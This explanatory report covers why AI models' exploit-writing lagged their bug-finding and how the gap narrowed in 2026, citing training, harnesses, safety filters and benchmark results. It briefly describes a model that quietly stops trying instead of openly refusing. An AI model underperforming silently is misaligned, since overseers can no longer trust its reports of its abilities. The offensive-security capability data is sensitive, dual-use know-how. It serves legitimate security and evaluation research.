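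Exploit writing is also well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, says this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check an exploit, for example by testing whether it recovers a secret. Lee and Brumley argue that an automatic grader is better for training than an AI judge, because a judge's verdicts may vary and inconsistent rewards make it harder for a model to learn.

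Z.ai has given the most detailed account. All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai gave the model a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces to practise in, many of them built by AI agents. Z.ai also split the records of long tasks into condensed segments, so the model could learn from tasks too long to process at once.

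Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. The DeepLearning.AI article agrees, but says Z.ai had not intended such a large rise in exploit skill. Z.ai's model card calls the ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. These accounts are compatible if practice at finding flaws also taught the model to exploit them. But the DeepLearning.AI article also says the model improved by pursuing rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, exploit writing was part of the training, even if Z.ai did not plan for it to improve so much.

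The table uses Z.ai's own results. Terminal Bench and DeepSWE are tests of general computer work and software engineering.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.1 times |
| ExploitBench (capabilities shown) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 2.2 times |
| ExploitGym (exploits in two hours) | 29 | 105 | 3.6 times |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% | 1.4 times |
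| Terminal Bench 3.0 | 4.6% | 28.3% | 6.2 times |

Scores rose more on security tests that go further beyond triggering a flaw, as expected if the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. CyberGym also had less room for improvement. But the largest increase was on Terminal Bench 3.0, where a model can take up to 600 turns over ten hours. Practice at finding vulnerabilities is unlikely to explain that increase, so much of the progress in exploit writing probably came from models getting better at long computer tasks in general.

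Specialised training can improve exploit writing further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber exploited 50% more bugs than GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym, although the two had similar CyberGym scores. There is therefore strong evidence that post-training can greatly improve exploit writing, but it's much less clear how much of that training has to involve security.

### Better harnesses

A better harness can help a model that is close to succeeding. GPT-5.5 built engine primitives on 13 V8 bugs in the plain harness and on 20 in OpenAI's own harness, where it also completed an exploit that it had nearly finished in the plain one.

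Mythos Preview did better in the plain harness than GPT-5.5 did in its best one, so the harness doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead. Carlini and colleagues also searched for zero-days with the same simple harness that Anthropic had used for earlier models. One copy of the model ranked files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and other copies then worked on different files in parallel.

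Better harnesses raised some models' scores but were probably a minor cause of the jump in 2026. They mattered more over a longer period, because even a very capable chatbot can't debug an exploit if it has no way to run a program.

### Refusals and safety filters

Some of the apparent lag could have come from models that were able to write exploits but wouldn't. The *AIpocalypse* post says that some leading models help with the earlier stages but hold back at the exploit stage. Such a model would look good at discovery and bad at exploitation whatever its real ability. OpenAI's default filters had an even stronger effect in ExploitGym, cutting GPT-5.5's total from 120 exploits to none.

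But researchers ran the main ExploitGym comparison without those filters, and GPT-5.4 refused only 4% of the tasks. In ExploitBench, several public models built primitives inside V8 and then failed to get past the sandbox, which doesn't look like a refusal to write exploits. Anthropic's Firefox team also got hundreds of real exploit attempts from the company's own model.

Filters and refusals therefore kept ordinary users from seeing much of what the models could do, but they explain little of the lag that researchers measured. A model that stops trying without saying so is harder to identify than one that refuses. Opus 4.7 may have made only short attempts in ExploitGym because it was reluctant to write exploits, because it wrongly judged that the bugs weren't exploitable, or both.

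### Tests that stopped at the crash

Many security tests gave full credit for triggering a flaw. Lee and Brumley list several besides CyberGym, including Patch-to-PoC, in which models triggered crashes for 56% of a set of Linux kernel bugs. They call a crash a low bar for vulnerability research, since a fuzzer can produce one without understanding how to exploit the flaw.

Such tests could not show whether models were getting better at the later steps. A test that counts only finished exploits, on the other hand, misses partial progress. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice on the Firefox test, but it gained partial control in a larger number of trials. Someone who had seen only the full successes would have had less reason to expect 181 exploits a month later.

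The choice of tests is a good explanation for why the improvement surprised people. It doesn't explain why the older models failed, because they also failed on tests that measured every step.

### How much of the gap remains

A simple measure of the gap is the share of bugs a model triggered that it also exploited. The last row uses Anthropic's September test on open-source projects, where only the top grade, complete control over what the program does next, counts as an exploit.

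| Target | Model | Triggered | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| V8 | Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 18 | 49% |
| Firefox patches | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Firefox patches | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Windows kernel | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Windows kernel | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Linux kernel | GPT-6 Cyber | 1,724 | 948 | 55% |
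| Open-source projects | Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 650 | 17 | About 3% |

The strongest models exploited roughly half of the bugs they triggered in browsers and operating systems. The public Claude models triggered many of the same bugs but exploited few or none, so for them the lag was still large in mid-2026.

Many of the crashes in the open-source test probably can't lead to control of the program, so the 3% there doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 is worse than Mythos Preview. Only five of the 52 Debian bugs that Carnegie Mellon's researchers had checked by hand could lead to control. The browser and Windows tests, by contrast, used bugs that developers had already treated as security problems. A share below 100% is normal when some bugs can't be exploited, and only failures on exploitable bugs count as a lag in skill.

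By that standard, the lag has mostly disappeared for the best closed models on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of trials there, though the test let it choose the easiest flaws. The lag has also shrunk considerably for attacks on the Linux kernel from an ordinary account. In May, Mythos Preview exploited only 12 of the 193 kernel bugs in ExploitGym, but by November GPT-6 Cyber had exploited 948 flaws that its own system had found.

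A gap remains on harder targets. In April, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the Linux kernel bugs it found over a network, and in ExploitGym it repeated only 29% of its exploits when the main defences were on. GPT-6 Astra averaged 39.0% on V8 bugs from the summer of 2026, though some of those bugs may not be exploitable. Open-weight models are further behind. GLM-5.3 exploited 130 ExploitGym bugs in six hours, less than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

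For defenders, checking and fixing bugs may now be harder than finding or exploiting them. noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) reports that the CyberGym team went through 759 crashes and confirmed nine zero-days. Many crashes can come from the same bug, so the other 750 were not necessarily false alarms, but people still had to sort them.

Models can help judge which bugs matter. Anthropic's human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%. Models did less well at designing evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. There were too few people to check and repair the flaws that models found. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's findings were still unpatched in April, and Carlini and colleagues warned that Anthropic might eventually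 have to relax its rule that a person reviews every report.

Attackers don't have to fix anything or sort through every report, but they do need an exploitable flaw, and finding one can now be harder than writing the exploit. For example, GLM-5.3's attacks on the full Firefox browser all relied on one sandbox escape, which Mozilla has since fixed.
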